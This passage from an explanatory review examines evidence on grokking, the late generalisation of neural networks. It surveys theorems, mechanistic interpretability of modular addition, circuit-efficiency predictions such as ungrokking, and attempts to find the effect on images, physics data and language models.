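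The experiments covered two classification tasks, with five seeds each. One was a parity task in which three inputs determined the answer and 37 were noise. With typical starting values, validation accuracy rose well after training accuracy on both tasks, although it did not reach 100% on the simpler one. Removing the complexity penalty from the training objective eliminated the late rise.

Only two settings mattered for a Gaussian process fitted to a sine wave, so the researchers could plot the path that training took from different starting points. The model grokked from only one of three starting points, where it already fitted the training data closely but was too complex. They concluded that grokking can happen in any model that easily reaches a complex solution and then moves slowly to a simpler one because of a penalty on complexity. Their examples support this hypothesis but do not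 prove it. In the classification tasks, their measure of complexity also depended on settings that changed during training, so its values at different times are not directly comparable.

The starting values make the Gaussian processes better evidence than Miller and colleagues' linear regression, which grokked only with contrived starting weights. A 2025 study by Mallinar and colleagues, which Gning and Dohmatob cite, is closer to the original experiments. It found grokking on modular arithmetic itself in recursive feature machines, a non-neural method that repeatedly updates its features, so grokking on this task doesn't require a neural network.

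### From the theorems to the original experiments

The models make different predictions about weight decay, which helps to show which of them could explain a given experiment.

| Model | What ends the delay | Effect of stronger weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues' networks | The large starting weights shrink | Shorter delay, until the network cannot fit its data | Very late and gradual rise |
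| Harvard team's quadratic example | Features line up with the target | Not part of the example | Still groks |
| Gning and Dohmatob's model | The core signal outgrows the nuisance features | Longer delay, or failure | Still groks |
| Miller and colleagues' linear regression | The penalty removes weight from useless inputs | Not established | No late rise |

In most sweeps on modular arithmetic, stronger weight decay shortened the delay, until the decay was so strong that the network could not fit its training data. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' account but not with Gning and Dohmatob's. Gning and Dohmatob's model also cannot grok when it has more nuisance features than examples, because it can then fit the training data perfectly with nuisance features alone, leaving no error to make the core grow. Power and colleagues' transformer could memorise arbitrary answers, so the model is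 a poor match for it.

Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not cover that transformer either, because multiplying all of a transformer's weights by the same number does more than rescale its output. It also changes which inputs the network attends to. Of the proofs that Gning and Dohmatob discuss, the one by Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) is closest to the original task. It shows that, for modular addition, a network with fixed initial features is limited in what it can learn, and that certain networks with small enough weights generalise. This supports the idea that a network first finds a solution that fails to generalise and later finds one that does. The proof covers the actual task, but for a simpler kind of network.

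One theorem in Gning and Dohmatob's appendix is misstated. It says that held-out accuracy almost never reaches the target, which would rule out grokking altogether. The proof beneath it corrects this to the weaker claim that accuracy does not reach the target within any fixed time as the dataset grows. The main result is consistent with the corrected version.

These theorems are all compatible with the view that grokking is an artifact of the set-up, because they show that a delay must occur under certain conditions but don't estimate how often people meet those conditions when they train networks for other purposes. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, interprets grokking as a special case of a poorly initialised network, and lists ways to remove the delay, such as smaller starting weights or larger targets. The theorems support that interpretation where the delay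 depends on large starting weights. But Lyu and colleagues' network for modular addition grokked with ordinary starting weights, so unusually large ones are not always necessary.

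## Evidence from inside trained networks and from predictions

Mechanistic interpretability can show what a transformer has learned by the time its accuracy rises, which the theorems do not. It aims to work out which algorithm a trained network uses from its weights and internal activity. If the late accuracy depends on an algorithm that researchers can identify and switch off, it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of scoring. Researchers can also use a theory of grokking to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen, which is a harder test than fitting known curves.

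### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with strong weight decay and all the training pairs in every step. The network soon fitted its roughly 3,800 training pairs but generalised to the other 8,900 or so only after about 10,000 passes. Networks trained with four other random seeds also grokked.

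They found that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining the angles. It does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

A 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, shows how this works. To add 11 and 3, the method uses their angles, 330° and 90°. The cosine and sine of 330° are 0.866 and −0.5, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The cosine of the sum is 0.866 × 0 − (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.5) × 0 + 0.866 × 1 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by cos(*x* + *y* − *z*), where *x* and *y* are the angles of the two numbers being added and *z* is the answer's angle. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and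 the opposite hour, 8, scores −1.

With 113 positions, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using several circles. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to a number moves it 14 positions round the circle instead of one. The main network added up the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the result if all five count equally.

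| Distance from the right answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

An answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the right one at frequency 14, but far lower at frequency 35. Only the right answer gets the full score at every frequency.

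### Removing the algorithm

The network's internals fit this description closely. Its embeddings had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. A weighted sum of five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's about 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair of numbers). In the hidden layer, 433 of the 512 units each closely followed a single frequency.

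A formula can fit a network's output without describing what the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which delete or replace part of a network. Ten directions in the hidden layer represent the waves, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten wave directions | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten wave directions | 5.27 |
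| Delete all other frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the waves the network did worse than guessing. Keeping only the waves made it slightly better than the original network. The networks trained from the four other seeds used different sets of three or four frequencies, and deleting those frequencies from the scores raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

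The late accuracy depends on one identifiable computation and disappears when researchers remove it. Accuracy curves can't show this dependence, and neither selective reporting nor a convenient accuracy threshold would put that computation into the weights.

### Steady change during the flat stretch

Knowing the final algorithm also let the researchers look for it earlier in training, using two measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the network's scores, which shows how well the algorithm works without interference from memorised answers. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. If the network still relies on memorised answers, removing the frequencies raises the loss only slightly.

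In the main run, the network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the ordinary training and held-out losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was therefore already moving from memorised answers to the rule. From about pass 9,400 to pass 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared and the held-out loss dropped. By this account, the sudden rise in accuracy came late in a gradual process.

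The researchers chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network, and any quantity picked because it ends up large will tend to look as if it was growing. They partly answer this objection in a footnote, where they compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest, which requires no knowledge of the final network. The resulting curves were broadly similar. But they acknowledge that none of their measures predicts when accuracy will rise.

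### The same algorithm without a delay

The trigonometric algorithm explains what the network learned, but it can't be the cause of the delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60% or more of the table, the networks generalised immediately and used the same kind of algorithm.

Their other experiments also show how much the delay depends on the set-up. With a modulus of 53, networks never generalised at the usual weight decay, so they tried other strengths until they saw grokking at a strength of 5. With a modulus of 401, networks trained on 30% of the table generalised immediately at all six weight decay strengths tested. Networks trained on 20% also generalised immediately, but those trained on 10% or 5% only memorised. Any range of training fractions that produces grokking at that size must therefore be narrow, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding that grokking disappeared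 from their sweeps when the dataset grew.

Networks without weight decay or other regularisation did not grok in these experiments. Dropout could replace weight decay, but with light dropout the waves accounted for only 71 to 74% of the variation in the scores, so they describe those networks less completely. Nanda and colleagues also write that weaker weight decay slows grokking, but the average times they list show the opposite, probably because they swapped two of the numbers.

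Later work found other algorithms for modular addition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), a 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues named Nanda's algorithm the "clock", found an alternative they called the "pizza", and showed that one network can contain several algorithms in parallel. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites 2023 work in which networks without attention solved modular addition without trigonometric identities. Ootani found no circular embedding in his tiny transformer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into waves, are specific to modular addition, so other operations need a different description.

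These differences limit how far findings from one network apply to others. They don't cast doubt on the ablation results, because deleting the waves destroyed the accuracy however the network had produced them.

Researchers can also miss structure because of how they look for it. *Grokking on modular addition*, a public collection of training runs, includes a network built like Nanda's. A standard plot of the two directions in which the embeddings vary most looked the same before training, after memorisation and after the network had reached 100% held-out accuracy. The embeddings did contain the circle, but in other directions. A researcher who relied on that plot would have concluded that the network had not reorganised.

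### Predicting that a network will forget the rule

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned an explanation that Nanda's team had sketched into a theory with testable predictions. In this theory, a network can contain one circuit, or mechanism for turning inputs into answers, that memorises and another that follows the rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. According to the theory, grokking occurs when the rule-following circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. The network memorises first, and weight decay then gradually shifts the network towards the rule-following circuit.

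A simple simulation produced this pattern. It combined two fixed answer tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data, and let training adjust the strength of each. The delay appeared when the correct table was more efficient but slower to learn. When the researchers made both tables equally fast to learn, the delay vanished, and when they made the correct table less efficient, held-out loss never fell. This shows that these conditions are sufficient to produce the delay, though the researchers built the difference in speed into the simulation.

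The predictions come from considering dataset size. Memorising each new example requires larger weights, while a rule covers new examples without them. With very little data, memorising should therefore be the more efficient solution. The two are equally efficient at some larger, critical dataset size. If a network that has learned the rule then trains on less data than this, weight decay should push it back towards memorising, which Varma and colleagues called "ungrokking".

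To test it, they first trained networks on the whole addition table modulo 113, then continued training on a small part of it. As that part got smaller, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero over a fairly narrow range of sizes, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The theory also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the size at which accuracy fell, and the curves for different strengths almost overlapped. They saw ungrokking on other arithmetic and group tasks too, and on most of those the transition was again independent of weight decay.

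Ungrokking differs from the forgetting that often occurs when neural networks learn new skills, because the researchers only removed training examples and added no new or conflicting ones. The theory also predicted that the transition would be sharp and would not depend on weight decay. In an online discussion, a team member argued that most rival theories made no prediction about these results. According to the team member, one theory based on the difficulty of finding a good representation predicted that ungrokking would not happen, since the network already had the representation.

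The experiment supports the idea that dataset size determines which solution weight decay favours. It does not test the length of the delay, because the theory assumes the rule is slow to learn without explaining why, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question. They also say their account is incomplete for networks trained without weight decay, where others have seen grokking.

Varma and colleagues tested efficiency by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric algorithm. As predicted, memorising larger datasets required larger weights to produce the same output scores, while using the trigonometric algorithm did not. Results varied considerably between random seeds. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma said that the trigonometric algorithm is a family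 of algorithms, since networks can use different frequencies. He also called the assumption of two independent circuits "completely unrealistic", because they share many weights in a real network, but said the simplified model still made good predictions.

### Partial generalisation and failed predictions

Under the theory, a network trained near the critical size can end up with one dominant circuit, or with a mixture of both circuits that answers only some of the held-out pairs correctly. Varma and colleagues called the second outcome "semi-grokking". Since the theory permits it but doesn't require it, observing semi-grokking confirms the theory less strongly than observing ungrokking does.

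The researchers trained networks from ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended with partial generalisation, and the example they show reached 83% accuracy. They plotted all 200 runs, so readers can see how rare this outcome was. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully. In one, which they describe as cherry-picked, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million passes, stayed there for 10 million, then rose to 100%. They suspect that many of the partial runs would also have generalised fully with more training. If so, semi-grokking would often be a long pause rather than a stable mixture.

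The experiments did not support a single critical size. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already learned the whole table kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concluded that the concept of a critical size was oversimplified.

In the online discussion, the team member said that some of their more exact, quantitative predictions "fell pretty flat". For example, the team expected a circuit's scores to grow as a fixed power of the size of its weights, as in their simulation, but almost all their evidence seemed to contradict this. The team member acknowledged that they might have measured the wrong thing. The theory is therefore well supported on the direction of some effects, but much less so on their size.

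The paper reported that accuracy spiked several times during semi-grokking and left the cause to future work, but the spikes were probably not real. In written answers published in Arize AI's *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, Rohin Shah, who co-led the research, said they were likely due to a bug the team had recently found in its graphing code. He did not question the other results. He also explained that the team had estimated the critical size at 500 to 1,000 pairs, well below the sizes it used to look for semi-grokking. The team chose larger sizes because training takes extremely long near the estimate, and it relied on unusual seeds to produce evenly matched circuits.

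### Computing the destination before training

Nanda and colleagues found the useful frequencies by examining a finished network. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) reported a way to compute the corresponding structure before training begins. Their main task was S₅, the group of 120 rearrangements that Power and colleagues had also used. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of its table, using 20 seeds. Every network fitted its training data by step 390, but held-out accuracy took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95%, with individual runs ranging from 27,600 to 160,500.

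Each coordinate of the network's embeddings is a pattern of 120 values, one for each rearrangement. In modular addition, the useful patterns are cosine and sine waves. Group theory provides similar families of patterns for other operations, and researchers can calculate them from the operation table. Jeong and colleagues proved that, up to a small choice, only one kind of subspace respects the symmetry of the task, distinguishes all the elements and contains its families in full. They called this the right subspace. For S₅, the two smallest such subspaces each have 16 of the 120 dimensions.

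When they restricted the embeddings to it throughout training, the delay disappeared in all 20 runs. They also tried several alternatives.

| Change to the embeddings | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Median grokking step 64,050 |
| Keep them in the right subspace throughout | Median grokking step 150 |
| Put them in the right subspace once, at the start | Grokking at steps 240 to 270 |
| Keep them in a random subspace of the same size | Never fitted the training data |
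| Start them closer to a random subspace | No speed-up |
| Use half of a required family of patterns | Never grokked |

The failures with random subspaces rule out the possibility that any simplification of the embeddings would help. Starting closer to the right subspace, without holding the network there, also shortened the delay. Jeong and colleagues measured closeness by alignment, the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the subspace. A random start has an alignment of about 0.133, since 16 is 13.3% of 120. Before collecting the data, they registered five possible formulas relating alignment to the grokking step, and the best fit was the one they had expected:

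grokking step = *t*₀ + *C* / (initial alignment)^*p*.

Here *t*₀, *C* and *p* are constants estimated from the data. With their estimate of 3.2 for *p*, doubling the initial alignment cuts the part of the delay above *t*₀ about ninefold. They fitted the formula only to runs that had a head start, and it predicted a median of 63,158 for ordinary runs, within 1.4% of the actual figure. The match must be partly luck, given how widely the 20 runs varied. A second set of seeds gave a *p* of 4.4, which would make the cut about 21-fold, so the general shape of the relationship is better established than the numbers.

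### Explanation or answer key?

On its own, the drop to 150 steps is weak evidence about the cause of the delay. Jeong and colleagues computed the subspace from the structure of the whole operation table, including the part they held out from the network. The subspace doesn't list the answers, but it excludes 104 of the 120 dimensions and with them most arrangements that don't fit the rule. Almost any theory would predict that a network learns faster with this much help. The researchers acknowledge that the method uses "oracle information" and do not propose it as a practical way to speed up training.

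Jeong and colleagues also removed the right subspace, leaving patterns that do not distinguish some of the 120 elements. Across 163 combinations of group, task and patterns, accuracy stopped close to limits they had calculated in advance. In one version on S₅, all ten seeds got exactly 149 of the 8,640 held-out pairs right, as calculated. No network could beat those limits, because the restriction had removed necessary information from the input. As they say, this confirms their calculation of the limit, not their claim that the delay is a search.

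The better evidence comes from the runs that were given no help, where alignment rose from 0.133 to a median of 0.545 when the network grokked and 0.905 at the end of training. During much of the delay, the part of the output that reflected the group's structure came almost entirely from a pattern that only distinguishes rearrangements made from an even number of swaps from those made from an odd number. That pattern alone can't give more than one correct answer in 60.

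To test whether alignment was a cause of grokking or only a sign of progress, the researchers interrupted five ordinary runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings towards the right subspace. All five then grokked sooner, with the delay shortened by a median factor of 2.2. Restarting without the rotation had no effect. The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.4.

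These results are good evidence that the network spends much of the delay finding suitable embeddings. They don't explain why an unaided search takes about 64,000 steps, and the mechanism behind the formula hasn't been established. Eight of the 20 ordinary runs generalised fully with a final alignment of only 0.33 to 0.58, so the network doesn't need to reach the subspace exactly.

The delay also depended on the training method. With small batches instead of the full training set, or with a simpler optimiser, ordinary networks memorised and generalised almost together. With the right subspace, networks still generalised 74 times sooner using small batches and 22 times sooner using the simpler optimiser. The task therefore seems to determine what the network has to learn, while the gap between memorising and generalising depends on the relative speed of the two. This is consistent with the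 view that the delay is partly an artifact of the set-up, even though the learning is real.

### Measurements taken at the wrong moment

Studies of mechanisms can produce their own measurement artifacts, even when the accuracy curve is sound. A common shortcut is to measure a network's internal complexity when its held-out accuracy jumps and treat the result as a property of the finished solution. Truong's two networks looked alike at grokking but very different later. In his July 2026 audit, he checked the shortcut more widely by tracking the effective rank of the embeddings long after networks had grokked.

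In MLPs trained on modular addition and multiplication, the effective rank at the moment of grokking was three to five times its final value. In the addition networks that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. In a transformer, the rank at grokking was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. After generalising, the MLPs typically took another 17,000 or 18,000 steps to simplify, about as long as they had taken to grok. Two other measures of complexity fell in the same way, so effective rank isn't the only measure that overstates a network's final complexity when taken at grokking.

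Jeong and colleagues' alignment results show the same danger. Someone who recorded alignment only at the moment of grokking would have reported 0.545 and missed the later rise to 0.905. Nanda and colleagues avoided this mistake by tracking their measures throughout training. Truong's audit shows that the shortcut is unsafe, but it does not identify any published study that reached a wrong conclusion this way, so we can't tell from it how often the shortcut has misled researchers.

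The size of the error also depends on the network's design. In a small experiment, a transformer without layer normalisation had completed 87% of its simplification by the time it grokked. Adding layer normalisation and changing nothing else reduced the figure to 25%. Truong suspected that this was because layer normalisation makes a network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, but that explanation failed a test whose criteria he had set in advance.

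Waiting longer does not always solve the problem. Some MLPs settled at a rank of about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later in training, so a researcher who took the first plateau for the final state would have repeated the mistake. Truong also had to correct his own conclusion that the time to simplify closely follows the limit on the size of the weights. The rank correlation was 0.95 with five limits but fell to 0.29 when he extended the experiment to nine.

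## Searches outside small synthetic tasks

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tasks small enough that every possible example fits in one table. In a 2025 position paper, Jeffares and van der Schaar called grokking an edge case because they had found little sign of it in practical applications. They grouped it with double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well on its own. At NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, 149 main-track papers mentioned at least one of the three.

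### The argument from practice

They knew of no study that had produced grokking on images or text without greatly enlarging the initial weights. As an example from a realistic setting, they cited a failed attempt to produce it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on multiplication.

They wanted researchers to keep studying the subject. Experiments on grokking are cheap, need little specialist knowledge and suit mathematical analysis, so they are a good place to find errors in general theories of how networks learn. They recommended recording exactly which data, architectures and training methods produce an effect, sharing code for standard examples, comparing rival explanations directly, preregistering studies, and publishing replications and negative results. They also wanted researchers to ask from the start how an explanation could help outside its original setting. They answered the objection that nobody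 can predict which research will prove useful by saying that a rough estimate is still better than chance.

The paper reviews other people's experiments, so its claim about practice can be no stronger than their evidence. Few of those experiments tested for grokking under ordinary conditions, and the GPT-3 study tested for something else.

### Images, film reviews and molecules

The best-known delays on natural data come from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*. All three had also worked on the phase diagrams in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. They explain the delays using the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They trained networks with the norm held at different values and plotted the losses. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high at very small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was lowest at intermediate norms and rose on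 both sides, forming a U-shaped curve.

A network that starts above the band can quickly find weights that fit its training data but generalise badly. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the band. If the starting norm is *r* times the norm of the band, the delay is about ln(*r*) / (*hw*) steps for a learning rate *h* and weight decay *w*. Lyu and colleagues later proved a result of the same form. A network that starts inside the band should generalise without a delay, and the standard starting weights in common software usually have a norm no larger than the band's. If this account is right, grokking should be rare in ordinary training.

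To produce it, Liu and colleagues enlarged the starting weights and trained on small parts of three standard datasets.

| Data | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 of 60,000 | Enlarged, ninefold in one set of runs | Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training data |
| Film reviews (IMDb), classed as positive or negative | 1,000 of 50,000 | 6 times standard | Fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise at around 1,000 |
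| Molecules (QM9), with one physical property to predict | 200 of about 134,000 | 3 times standard | Test loss fell sharply at around step 10,000 |

With standard starting weights, the paper reports no delay on any of the three tasks. It describes the delay on the film reviews as weak, and the comparison run for that task also had no weight decay, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. On the molecule task, the late change appeared in the loss itself, so an accuracy threshold cannot have created it.

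These experiments support both sides. They show that a network can generalise late on images of digits and on English text, and that the time this took on digits was inversely proportional to weight decay between strengths of 0.1 and 1. But the researchers had to discard most of the data and start the weights at unusual values, which is what critics mean by a set-up artifact. Liu and colleagues called the approach "a bit artificial" and said it did not explain why arithmetic shows grokking with standard starting weights.

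They proposed a separate explanation for arithmetic. A network can classify most handwritten digits correctly without learning a better way to represent them, but with a poor representation it does no better than chance on modular addition. The weight norm rises as the network memorises the addition table, and falls below its starting value only when the network generalises. When they held the norm at 0.8 times its starting value throughout training, the delay on modular addition almost disappeared. Training on arithmetic therefore makes the weights too large without intervention, whereas on images the researchers had to make them too large themselves.

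Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the norm acts as a threshold. When the norm was free to change, networks trained on modular addition generalised at nearly the same norm every time. Networks held above or below that norm also generalised, so no single value was necessary, but the norm affected how long they took. By the fitted formula, holding it 10% higher roughly doubled the time they took to generalise. Truong and colleagues also describe work by Golechha, who reported grokking on MNIST and IMDb without weight decay and while the norm was growing. If that result is right, the account in *Omnigrok* does not cover every delay on natural data.

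Some delays on images are even weaker evidence about ordinary training. In *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026) changed the training method at a randomly chosen point thousands of passes into training on MNIST. Accuracy jumped within 80 passes of the change, so the point they chose determined how long the delay lasted.

### A model from physics

In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) used data from a simple model of magnetism. Each example is an 8-by-8 grid of spins that point up or down, and its energy depends on how many neighbouring spins agree. They trained a plain network on 4,000 grids to classify them into four energy ranges.

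In one experiment, researchers multiplied the standard starting weights by seven and chose the weight decay so that grokking would occur. Test accuracy stayed at about 55% while the network overfitted, then rose between roughly 10,000 and 17,000 passes and levelled off at about 83%. Standard starting weights suppressed the delay, as did dropout that switched off only 4% of the units in each hidden layer.

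The result extends the *Omnigrok* method to another kind of data, although these grids are also computer-generated. It matches the original pattern only loosely. Guessing among four equally common energy ranges gives 25% accuracy, so the network already predicted energy better than chance before the late rise, and its accuracy never came close to perfect.

Hutchison and Yevick nevertheless described the early predictions as meaningless because of a second test, in which they flipped two spins in each training grid. About 80% of the altered grids stayed in the same energy range, so copying the original grid's answer would have scored about 80%, but the network scored 55%. This is good evidence that the network had not learned to treat similar grids alike, but it doesn't show that the network had learned nothing.

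### Late robustness to altered images

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, made a broader claim and did not need enlarged starting weights. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. After each training update, they used the gradient of the network's loss to generate new adversarial examples from the test data, and measured how many the network classified correctly.

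"Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why" describes training a ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test images levelled off first. Accuracy on adversarial images began to rise after about 10,000 steps and had almost caught up by 200,000. The paper calls this "delayed robustness" and also reports it in other image networks and in a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare.

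Their explanation starts from how these networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions. Within each region, the network's output is a linear function of the input, and that function changes at the borders. The researchers counted the borders near each image, and the count usually fell, rose and then fell again. During the last fall, borders moved away from the images and towards the boundary between classes, so a small change to an image became less likely to carry it across a border. Robustness improved during this stage.

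A gradient-based attack can make a network look robust when it isn't, however. If the network's scores grow so large that its gradients vanish, as in the rounding failures that Prieto and colleagues studied, the attack has little to follow. Later work makes this explanation less likely. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack, which combines several different attacks, and again saw late robustness in image and text models.

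They linked this late robustness to massive activations, a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. In a GPT-style model, 59% of predictions stayed the same under attack. Setting the four largest activations to zero cut this to 2%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 57%. Zeroing the four largest also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so it harmed more than robustness. They also tested Pythia 160M, a language model trained on a large general collection of text. Only 7% of its predictions survived the attack, so that model developed at best slight robustness late in training.

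**Is delayed robustness grokking?** In Power and colleagues' headline run, the network had fitted its training data while its accuracy on held-out data from the same table was still at chance. The ResNet was already accurate on ordinary held-out images before its robustness rose, so by the original definition its generalisation was not delayed. The late improvement was in a different ability, classifying inputs designed to fool it. Humayun and colleagues openly presented delayed robustness as a new form of grokking, and Fahradyan and colleagues kept the term. Jeffares and van der Schaar classed late gains in robustness as an extension of the original idea, which seems the better description.

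If "grokking" covers any ability that improves after some other score has levelled off, almost every long training run will contain an example, and the claim that networks always grok becomes easy to meet. Readers may then mistake evidence of late robustness for evidence that delayed generalisation is common. The two effects may also have different causes. In the digit experiments, raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed robustness, but on arithmetic tasks stronger decay usually makes generalisation happen earlier.

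Even in the wider sense, "always" is too strong. Humayun and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a standard part of a ResNet that rescales internal signals using averages over each batch. When they left it in, late robustness disappeared or came much later.

### Language models that see the same data many times

Searches for grokking in language models differ mainly in what they count as memorising and generalising. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on invented facts. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* tracked grammar learning in much smaller models.

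| Study | Measure of memorisation | Measure of generalisation | Repeated training data? | Fits the original definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy on training facts | Accuracy on unseen combinations of known facts | Yes, over 1,000 passes | Yes |
| Dziri and colleagues | Accuracy on problems of the trained kind | Accuracy on problems beyond the trained range | Yes, up to 60 passes | No, and no late rise |
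| Li and colleagues | Low, stable loss on samples of training text | Benchmark scores after light fine-tuning | Hardly | No |
| *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* | Accuracy on items whose key phrase occurred in training | Accuracy on items whose key phrase did not | Hardly | No |

Wang and colleagues came closest to the original result. Their model had to combine facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to output the year Barack's wife was born, without writing out the intermediate step. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 basic facts and a large sample of two-step conclusions. They then tested it on other two-step conclusions from the same facts.

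The model passed 99% training accuracy at about 14,000 steps, or roughly 23 passes through the data. Until then, its accuracy on unseen conclusions had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,100 passes. The researchers used a standard transformer and did not rely on enlarged starting weights. Grokking therefore extends beyond arithmetic to a task that resembles something people want language models to do. However, the data were still synthetic, and each entity and relation had its own symbol.

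The researchers also set aside 5% of the basic facts, which the model saw only individually, never as part of a two-step conclusion. The model never learned to combine these facts, even after 2 million training steps. Its late generalisation was limited to new combinations of facts that it had already practised combining with others.

"Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners" complicates the view that grokking fades as datasets grow. Adding entities while keeping the ratio of conclusions to basic facts fixed hardly changed the relative delay. With 18 conclusions per basic fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting its training data. A large dataset can therefore still produce a long delay if it contains few examples of the rule relative to basic facts.

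He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found that more varied data could replace prolonged training on a similar task. Their transformer reuses the same weights in several layers, which lets it combine even facts it has seen only individually. It fitted its training data at about 100,000 steps, but its accuracy on those combinations stabilised only after a million. When they added training questions that used each of those facts in both positions, the model reached the same kind of solution within 300,000 steps and adapted to new facts equally well.

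When they added questions for the second position only, accuracy still rose late, but the model, unlike the others, did not work out the intermediate entity. They called this "fake" grokking, and the model adapted less well to new facts. Two models can show the same late rise in accuracy but have learned different things, which is another reason to look inside a network before calling its late improvement understanding.

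In the failed attempt that Jeffares and van der Schaar cited, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000. They spent another $40,000 on 40 passes through a version of the data with written working. Accuracy on problems outside the trained range did not improve.

But GPT-3 was already almost perfect on new problems of the kind it had trained on. That is the sort of generalisation Power and colleagues had measured, so there was almost no room for a delayed improvement. The experiment tested whether long training also teaches a model to handle harder problems, and found that it did not. Wang and colleagues found the same for combinations of their set-aside facts. Sixty passes is also short compared with the 1,100 or more that their model needed. The result is good evidence against the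 idea that long training alone produces a general algorithm, but weak evidence that grokking in the original sense is absent from realistic tasks.

### Pretraining on text seen once

Developers train most large language models on a huge collection of text, using most passages only once. The loss on each new batch, measured before the model trains on it, is therefore already a loss on unseen data. Training and held-out performance can differ only a little, so the original grokking pattern can hardly appear, and researchers who look for grokking in pretraining have to redefine it.

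Li and colleagues studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its sub-networks. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, common sense and chemistry.

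Benchmark scores generally improved after the model had memorised many passages. But the researchers acknowledged that the usual pattern, in which a network memorises most of its data together and later improves on most test items together, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". They looked instead for "local grokking" by grouping passages by when the loss settled, grouping benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, and pairing groups with similar text. In the pairs they show, the loss is flat before accuracy jumps.

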